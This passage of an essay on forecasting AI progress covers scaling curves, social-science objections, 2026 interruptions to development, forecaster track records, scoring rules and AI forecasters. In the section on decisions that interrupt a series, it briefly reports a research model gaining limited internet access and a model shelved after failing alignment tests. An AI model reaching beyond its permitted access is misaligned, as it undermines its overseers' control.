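Estimates from first principles are much less useful for setting a date. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that around 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the human brain, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning over that time would take about 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about 20 times as many and could not do most people's jobs. Turning the estimate into a date requires a figure for how efficiently an AI system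 learns compared with a brain. The range also spans four orders of magnitude, which is more than six years of growth if compute increases fourfold a year.

Evidence from 2026 also counts against Erdil's claim about experiments, at least in its strong form. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without growing its training compute any faster, and METR attributes most of the gain to AI. This doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, and METR's finding covers checkable tasks rather than all remote work. But a forecaster who assumed that limited compute would keep AI's contribution small would have missed the largest change in the inputs this year.

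For the next year or two, the pace METR has measured is a better basis for forecasts than either a brain estimate or a full simulation. The simulation is more useful for estimating what would happen if compute growth slowed or AI took over more of the research. Beyond about 2030, limits on spending deserve more weight than any exponential trend fitted to the past few years.

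## Where ideas from the social sciences fail for engineered systems

Arguments about AI forecasts often borrow four ideas from the social sciences: regularities in human affairs decay, nobody can predict future knowledge, little usually changes, and new technology spreads slowly. Each is well supported in its own field. They are relevant to AI because people decide how much to spend on it, but they are only partly true of the engineering itself.

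### Regularities that decay as people learn

The economist Robert Lucas applied this idea to economic policy in 1976. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some governments accepted a little more inflation in the hope of creating jobs. In the 1970s many countries got high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas explained that the old pattern depended on how workers and firms expected prices to change. Once governments tried to exploit the pattern, people changed their expectations and it disappeared. Almond and Genco's "soft" regularities in voting fade for a similar reason. If AI trends behaved this way, they should fail soon after companies started planning around them.

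The relation between compute and training error does not depend on anyone's expectations. A developer trains a series of small models, each with more compute than the last, and measures how badly each one predicts text that was not in its training data. The errors lie close to a curve:

*L*(*C*) = *c* + *aC*^(−*b*).

A developer can predict a large model's loss from smaller training runs with the formula *L* = *c* + *aC*⁻ᵇ, where *L* is the prediction error, or loss, and *C* is the training compute. The constant *c* is a floor that no amount of compute removes, while *a* and *b* depend on the model's design and its data. Suppose that runs of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations have losses of 1.50, 1.29 and 1.13. These losses fit a *c* of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.1, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor. The formula then gives a loss of 0.90 for a run of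 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times larger than the largest of the three. The developer can check the method without new training runs by leaving out the largest small run and predicting its loss from the others.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-4. According to its March 2023 technical report, the company fitted such a curve to models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. In 2024, Samir Gadre and colleagues trained 104 small models and predicted the loss of runs that used 300 times as much compute. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study reinforcement learning, which had lacked such curves, and found that early results could predict how much a longer run would gain.

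What researchers learn changes the curve of AI progress. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later Hoffmann's team at DeepMind showed that this left models with too little training text. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion, using the same training compute. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found mistakes in one of the three methods the DeepMind team had used, and the corrected version agreed with the other two.

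A model trained today with the 2020 recipe will still follow the 2020 curve, because better training methods produce better curves without changing the old one. Social scientists cannot rerun the American elections of the 1950s with voters who have forgotten the 1960s.

### Why error is easier to predict than skill

Loss is smooth because it averages over a great many predictions, but the same averaging hides individual skills. Suppose one prediction in a thousand is a digit in the answer to a sum. On those predictions, a model that guesses evenly among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and a model that is certain of the right digit has a loss of zero. Learning arithmetic perfectly would therefore lower the average loss by about 0.0023, which is too little to notice when the average is about 0.9.

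According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's score on a set of short programming problems from models trained with up to a thousand times less compute. In another test, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. OpenAI's smaller models did worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the trend would have given a forecast in the wrong direction. Gadre's team found the average of many tests easier to predict than a single test.

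Training after the main run also makes loss a weaker guide to ability, as with GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but very different abilities. A forecaster can therefore be confident about the loss of a planned run, fairly confident about an average over many tests, and much less confident about a particular skill.

The idea of decay applies better to the link between scores and usefulness. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it as a means of control. Benchmark scores can likewise stop tracking usefulness when companies train towards the benchmark. This has mostly not happened to loss, because few outsiders judged companies by it. That may change. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published the record of its pretraining perplexity, urged other companies to publish theirs, and proposed perplexity as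 a measure for pacing development. If perplexity were limited for this purpose, a company could hold its loss steady and put the compute into reinforcement learning, and the loss curve would then be a poor measure of its progress.

### Popper and the next idea

Popper made the more radical argument, according to Mises Wire, that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge influences it and nobody can predict that growth by rational methods.

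The argument depends mainly on its second step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Someone who could describe next year's best training method in detail would already have discovered it.

Forecasters cannot name the next idea, but they rarely need to, because capability depends on the combined effect of many ideas, and they can estimate the rate of ideas from the past. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5-fold in an average year, through independent ideas of equal size that arrive at random. If about 50 arrive each year, each improves efficiency by about 2.5%. The number of ideas typically varies by about seven either way, so the yearly gain is usually between 2.9-fold and 4.2-fold. With an average of five ideas a year, the range widens to between twofold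 and sixfold. With an average of one, there is a 37% chance that a given year brings no idea and so no gain.

So Popper's argument becomes stronger again as the number of ideas shrinks. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Counting earlier physics papers would not have predicted when he would think of it.

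It is harder to tell in advance whether progress depends on one idea. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) reported in August 2024 that some researchers thought language models were unsuited to tasks that require a lot of independent action. If they were right, progress would have paused while the field switched to another approach. Language models now complete tasks that take people a working week. Either no new idea was needed, or a series of smaller ones was enough.

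Forecasters can check whether a score rises as developers add compute and training to existing methods. If it stays near zero, a new idea may be needed, and there is little basis for forecasting a date. If it rises, even slowly, existing methods are working. On METR's test of designing evaluations, the best models went from clearly below the bar to borderline within a year, which looks more like slow progress with existing methods than a wait for a new idea.

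Popper had a related objection to extrapolating from a single history. In a passage that Farnam Street discusses, he points out that watching one caterpillar grow will not help anyone foresee the butterfly. Developers have trained thousands of models and can train more, so AI training avoids this objection. But research has never been fully automated in any field, so trends in loss or time horizons give much weaker evidence about what would follow the full automation of AI research.

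METR's staff saw scores for Anthropic models that the public had not yet heard of. A forecast of public AI capabilities for the next few months is therefore partly an estimate of what a few companies already know, and Popper's argument against predicting future knowledge doesn't rule that out.

### Base rates that favour little change

Political forecasters learn to start from the *base rate*, the frequency with which something happens in similar cases. For most political questions it favours the status quo. Few governments fall in a given month and few borders move in a given year, because institutions resist change and leaders defend arrangements that benefit them. *Predictions*, a 2009 post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, rates projecting stable trends into the near future as the most defensible kind of social forecast. Specific events are the hardest to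 forecast, and the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Great Depression both surprised the experts.

When investment in a technology is rising, "no change" is an extreme forecast, because it can be right only if the investment stops producing improvements. A forecast of no change in time horizons, made when GPT-5 came out, would have been too low by a factor of 13 after fourteen months. The slower trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

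The base rate needs to describe the pace of progress instead of its level. Economics offers a serious candidate, diminishing returns. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites the finding of Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Bloom's team calculated that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year.

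AI algorithms improve faster than chips did. If their efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, its growth rate is about 3.6 times that of chip density. If ideas also get harder to find 3.6 times as fast as they did for chips, research effort has to grow by about a quarter each year to keep the pace constant. Spending at the leading companies has grown much faster than that, at several-fold a year. Diminishing returns are real, but they would slow AI noticeably only if the growth of research effort fell a long way. The comparison with chips is loose, and the difficulty of finding ideas could be rising faster in AI than this estimate assumes.

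A base rate of little change is useful here for estimating how often enthusiasm for AI collapses. Funding fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s. The field has had two such "AI winters" in the 70 years since it was named, so Laplace's rule gives about a 4% chance of another in any year, or 12% over three years. Leicht warned in 2024 that big investors might pull back, since frontier AI had not made a substantial profit and needed more and more capital. Since then, revenue has multiplied and investment has continued. The early winters also hit a small field that relied heavily on government grants. A forecaster might adjust the 4% up or down, but has no reason to set it at zero.

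### Slow diffusion and "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most influential case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They distinguish four stages: *invention*, the development of new AI methods; *innovation*, the making of products from those methods; *adoption*, the decision to use a product; and *diffusion*, its wider spread through the economy. They expect transformative effects to take decades because each stage has its own speed limits.

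There is good historical evidence that new technology can take decades to change how people work. American power stations opened in the 1880s, but the economist Paul David found that factories gained little productivity from electricity until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around small electric motors. In AI, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. But according to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now employs 55% more radiologists than it did then, while using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology.

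Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They noted that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market because growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate.

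None of this is evidence about what AI systems will be able to do. Citing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay against a forecast of time horizons misreads it, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They thought it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 won them new supporters, and said a breakthrough should not drive supporters away. They also consider capabilities easier to predict than social effects. For example, they called Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like "eerily accurate" about the technology, while most of its social predictions pointed in the wrong direction.

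Narayanan and Kapoor have also made claims about capability, which have to be judged on evidence about capability. In *At a glance*, a list of their own essays, they summarize one from June 2024 as "Scaling will run out. The question is when." That forecast can never be proved wrong because it gives no date. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere near *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve their own successors. That claim looks doubtful now if METR is right that AI use accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, although METR did not show that the process can sustain itself.

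Another of their claims has held up better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the gap between AI performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. They asked frontier agents to write research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. METR also reports weak results on work that needs judgement, which is consistent with this gap.

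They reply to the argument from self-improvement that the limits lie outside the AI. A system that redesigns itself still has to wait for clinical trials, for court rulings and for companies to change their habits. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that sort. By November he and his co-authors said explicitly that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly.

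The reply works for hospitals and courts. It works less well for AI companies, where the people who build a tool can start using it the same day. Diffusion within these companies matters most for future capability and meets the fewest obstacles. Misuse is another exception, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because an attacker does not need an organisation to change its workflow.

Slow adoption could still slow capability progress by limiting spending on data centres. Companies fund new data centres partly from revenue and partly from investors who expect future revenue. If customers take decades to reorganise their work, this spending will eventually have to slow until revenue catches up. Forecasters can mostly ignore this effect when predicting capabilities in 2027, but not in 2035.

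### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) retells Merton's best-known example, in which enough customers wrongly believe that their bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. Engineers are equally capable of making a false belief come true by acting on it.

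Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that the pattern persists partly because people believe it will. A company that expects its rivals to double density in two years has to do the same or lose customers, which helps sustain the doubling.

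In the 1990s American chip makers turned the belief into a plan by publishing a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade and ran until 2016. It set out what each generation of chips would need and when, so that the makers of lenses, chemicals and factory equipment could aim for the same dates. A forecaster who extended Moore's law in 1999 was therefore partly repeating the industry's own schedule.

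A plan can coordinate effort, but it cannot overcome physical limits. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's roadmap set targets for both transistor density and processor speed, and the same companies believed in both. It projected speeds above 11 gigahertz by 2010, but they levelled off at three to four gigahertz around 2005 because faster chips produced too much heat. The industry kept increasing density for years afterwards.

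METR's time-horizon chart now has some power to sustain the trend it measures. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score, that investors search the chart for signs of a slowdown, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the line rising. This can explain only part of the trend, because horizons had been lengthening since 2019 and METR first published the chart in March 2025. AI companies also have no shared timetable like the chip makers' roadmap.

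The chart's influence makes the trend more robust in some ways and more fragile in others. Competition for the top score will push companies to make up for a weak year with more effort. But if investors lost faith in the chart, spending would fall and the line would flatten, even if the underlying engineering had not changed. Competition also tempts companies to improve the score without improving the work, another example of Goodhart's law.

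Forecasts can also be self-defeating. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not the AI arrives. He criticises recent scenarios of gradual human disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who believe a frightening forecast may strike, protest or pass laws, and so prevent what it predicted.

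### Decisions that interrupt a series

In 2026, companies and governments interrupted AI development several times. According to an October analysis by Lawfare, a legal publication, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

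No statistical method applied to earlier scores could have predicted these events, and each affects the data differently. Anthropic's withdrawn models still existed, so a chart of the best score to date would not change, but a chart of what customers could use would show a drop for 19 days. The shelved model is missing from the public record, although OpenAI had built it. Only the training pause could have delayed capability. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, stopping all progress for 11 days would leave the time horizon about 7% shorter than it would otherwise have been, a difference far smaller than the error in measuring it.

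At the same doubling time, a halt as long as six months at every leading company would cut the horizon forecast for October 2027 from about 400 hours to about 127. Forecasters can include a possible halt as they would a jump, by giving it a probability. A 10% chance of such a halt hardly moves the median, but it makes outcomes at the low end of the range much more likely.

A halt may delay progress by less than its own length. Leicht points out that computing power keeps getting cheaper during a plateau, so progress afterwards can be explosive. Companies that stop training still take delivery of chips. The effect is weaker when investors cause the plateau, because they would also cancel orders.

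### Criticism of forecasts that treat AI as inevitable

Historians and sociologists object most strongly when a forecaster concludes from a continuing trend that nothing can stop it. Fisher and Severini, who work on government at Georgetown University, trace this habit back to 1904, when the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal production. He later predicted that progress would run in a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Forecasts based on S-curves, which sceptics favour, can fail too. Theodore Modis, who has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone else alive, estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

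Fisher and Severini's more important point is that if states and companies think human-level AI is inevitable, each has a reason to get there before the others, and the race brings it about. If such AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a story that treats technical advance as almost a law of nature. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers who treat AI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress behind.

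Historical evidence supports the critics on standards and deployment. Jedlička recalls that Britain's railways used rival track widths until an Act of Parliament set a standard in 1846. Steam engines could have pulled trains on either width, so engineering did not decide which became standard.

But people may not stop a technology even when they can. Calling AI inevitable amounts to forecasting that no one with the power to stop it will use that power. The events of 2026 count against the strong version of this forecast, since a government and a company both did, though the forced withdrawal and the training pause each lasted less than three weeks. On this evidence, a forecaster should expect interruptions, most of them short, but a handful of cases cannot show how likely a long one is.

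### Telling engineering from decisions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Forecasters in other fields have to state the conditions their predictions depend on.

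A curve fitted to small training runs gives a conditional prediction of the approximate loss a developer will get by training a given design with a given amount of compute. "A model with a 160-hour horizon will be on sale by October 2027" is a prophecy that depends on several decisions nobody has made yet. For each part of a forecast, the forecaster can ask who could make it false within a month by changing their mind. If nobody could, that part rests on engineering, and past data can supply the estimate and the error. If a particular company, investor or government could, the forecaster needs a probability for that decision.

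| Part of the forecast | Who could change it within a month | Basis for an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a run of known size and design | Nobody | Curve through smaller runs |
| Test scores at that loss | Nobody, though the relation is loose | Past models, with a wide interval |
| Pace of new algorithms | Research managers, by moving staff and chips | Past pace, if effort keeps growing |
| Compute next year | Few people, since companies have placed the orders | Data centres under construction |
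| Compute in five years | Investors | Scenarios for spending |
| Continued training and public release | A few companies and governments | Probabilities for each decision |

The random walk with a four-month doubling time, starting from 40 hours in October 2026, gives a 75% chance that a 160-hour model will exist a year later. If the forecaster puts the chance of avoiding a long halt at 90%, and the chance that the developer will have released the model by then at 85%, multiplying the three gives a 57% chance that it will have been released. Someone who thinks 30% is more realistic can then say whether they doubt the trend or expect a government to intervene. Evidence that would settle one of these disagreements would not help settle the other.

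The multiplication assumes that release decisions do not depend on capability, but in 2026 they did. OpenAI shelved a model because of how it behaved in tests, and the Commerce Department singled out Anthropic's two most advanced models. A forecast should therefore assign a lower chance of release to a more capable system.

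## Using forecasters' judgement and keeping score

Forecasters have to use judgement to estimate the chance that a government will halt a release or a company will shelve a model, because no past data series provides it. They also fall back on judgement when a test saturates, or when two forecasting models disagree and the record is too short to choose between them. They have now scored enough predictions about AI to show how far such judgement can be trusted.

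### Ways of asking

In a survey, many people answer the same questions once. In a tournament, forecasters give probabilities on questions that will have a definite answer by a set date, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. On a platform such as Metaculus, users can revise their forecasts at any time and the site combines them. In a panel, the same people answer repeatedly, so a change in the median reflects changed minds rather than different respondents.

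Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In late 2023 they asked 2,778 published AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time to allow for adoption. They add that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even with the same definition. A survey median is therefore better evidence of how opinion is shifting than of when a capability will arrive.

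### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions on subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

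| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages were 9.7% and 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain these misses. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year were 32 and 60 times too high.

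### Judgement against simple rules

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median forecast raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm. The institute notes that the questions favoured the algorithms, since many were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

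In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues made a similar comparison for six energy technologies. They compared experts' past cost forecasts with forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law that used only data available at the time. The models predicted 2019 costs more accurately overall than the experts did, but nearly all the forecasts from both underestimated progress. Simple models are therefore a useful benchmark for expert forecasts, but they can share the experts' bias.

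The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In the April and May 2026 wave of the survey, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months from the day the survey opened would give 3.4 hours, so the panel in effect extended the old trend. Doubling every four months would give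 6.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos before the survey closed.

Experts also gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, while superforecasters said 2028. Eight hours is only 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, and even the slow trend reaches it in the autumn of 2027. The experts' median date therefore implies a slowdown. A forecaster may have grounds to expect one, but should state them.

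The panel's experts gave 2050 as their median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20% moves the median to about 2057. The experts were also forecasting when most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists. The critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that respondents had probably misread an earlier question of this kind, and recommended also asking directly for a probability.

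### A better year for forecasters

People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI trends, collected forecasts from 421 people for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the medians with the results:

| Quantity | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
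| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

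Half of these forecasters expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical, but those who expected this early were about as accurate as those who expected it later. On Cybench, some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing an alarming score. Many assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but the actual rate was about 4.8-fold, measured from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

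### Did the errors run in one direction?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and events they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

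In January, Cotra gave five AI milestones an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five others a 20% chance, which implies that about five should happen by the end of the year. When she scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), two had clearly happened, including a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and two more arguably had. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

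The clearest overestimate came from people who expected very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Forecasts about mathematics show how hard it is to interpret a miss. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance for 2026, and he cites this as an example of how top forecasters keep underestimating AI.

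Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see no bias in forecasters' record on AI. They argue that a 5% event should happen one time in 20, and that all AI capabilities rise together, so a long list of misses could amount to one piece of bad luck. That would be more convincing if the misses had stopped, but generalist forecasters underestimated AI in 2022, saw the results, and underestimated it again in 2026. Their forecasts of AI capability probably need an upward correction, while the scenarios of the most bullish insiders need a smaller downward one.

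### Opinion swings more than the data

The Metaculus date for general AI moved steadily earlier from 2021 to 2023, but it moved later during 2025. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports that it went from July 2031 at the start of that year to November 2033 a year later. The first reasoning models had caused great excitement, but it then became clear that training on checkable problems had not made models good at booking flights or organising events. Analysts also estimated that more than two-thirds of the gains came from letting models think for longer, a boost that companies would not be able to repeat because of limited chip supplies.

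By February 2026 opinion had reversed. Claude Opus 4.5 and the coding agents built on it had persuaded many programmers that they could hand over whole projects. In July, Wiblin (2026) reviewed the evidence again in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and withdrew part of his earlier argument. A Redwood Research analysis had found that AI completed tasks for around 3% of the human cost even as the tasks grew longer, so longer thinking was not making AI uneconomic. He moved his overall forecast to a date about one year earlier.

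Metaculus users pushed their date back by 28 months during a year in which the ECI stayed on its faster trend. Their reasons were sensible, but the most important one was based on little data. When a new argument conflicts with an established measure, a forecaster should move part of the way toward the argument and wait for the next few readings.

### How to score a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 10% to something that happened scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and one who gave 40% scores 0.36. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

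The rule also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but announces *q* has an expected score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. Exaggerating or hedging can only make the expected score worse.

The *logarithmic score* is −ln of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so 10% scores 2.30 and 40% scores 0.92. It penalises false certainty much more severely than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives an event 0.1% instead of 1% and it occurs, the Brier score barely changes, from 0.98 to 0.998, but the logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 6.9. On the four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament, superforecasters average 2.60 and experts 1.55.

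Forecasters can score a range with the *interval score*, where lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss. Epoch AI's ECI forecast for the end of 2026, 166.2 to 176.3, scores 10.1 if the result lands inside. A narrower forecast of 168 to 172 scores 4 if the result is 170, but 24 if it is 173. Time horizons should go into the formula as logarithms, so that an error from 40 hours to 80 is penalised as much as one from 40 to 20.

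### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses Brier scores to compare AI systems with superforecasters. The best AI score it cites improved from 0.117 to 0.102 between October 2024 and October 2025. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected from that trend that AI would reach parity in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July of that year, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median.

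That median dates from 2024, and the institute adjusts it statistically for newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares the AI systems with a fixed human benchmark. Dominus (2026) notes in *The copier line* that forecasters receive the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 human and AI forecasters reliably beat that price, so a system could score well by staying close to it.

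The Metaculus Cup is better evidence, since people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the round that ended in September 2026. The questions resolved within four months, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2030.

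Developers can back-test an AI forecaster's judgement, which they cannot do with a person, by restricting the system to old information and rerunning it on past questions. This works only if the model's training data did not contain the answers. But AI forecasters underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters did. Astral Codex Ten adds that telling a system to assume fast progress does not help, because the system raises every number without working through the consequences.

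### Why short-range skill may not carry over

Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within months. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives several reasons to doubt that their skill extends to questions about AI over many years. Forecasters improve by checking their answers, so a ten-year question gives them almost no practice. Habits that help in short contests, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think, may mislead forecasters over longer periods.

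He illustrates this with a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who says 2% has a worse record than someone who says almost zero. Suppose the second person says 0.1% and the disaster comes in the fiftieth year. For the first 49 years, the second person has the better score under both rules. After the disaster, their total Brier scores are nearly the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their total logarithmic scores are far apart (4.9 and 7.0). An organiser who picks forecasters by their Brier scores in quiet years will tend to pick people who never predict a jump.

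Sempere also points out that the targets are vague. A colleague of his knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. The choice of forecasters also matters, since his own group of successful forecasters expected far more from AI than the institute's superforecasters did. These objections apply most strongly to dates for AGI and least to next year's benchmark scores, which are clearly defined and soon known.

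### Broad timelines and what they cost

Toby Ord concludes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should hold either short or long timelines. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval is three to 100 years away.

He gives two main reasons. Well-informed people disagree widely, so anyone who makes a narrow forecast is assuming that most of them are wrong. Many of these people also have wide distributions. Kokotajlo, who is famous for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

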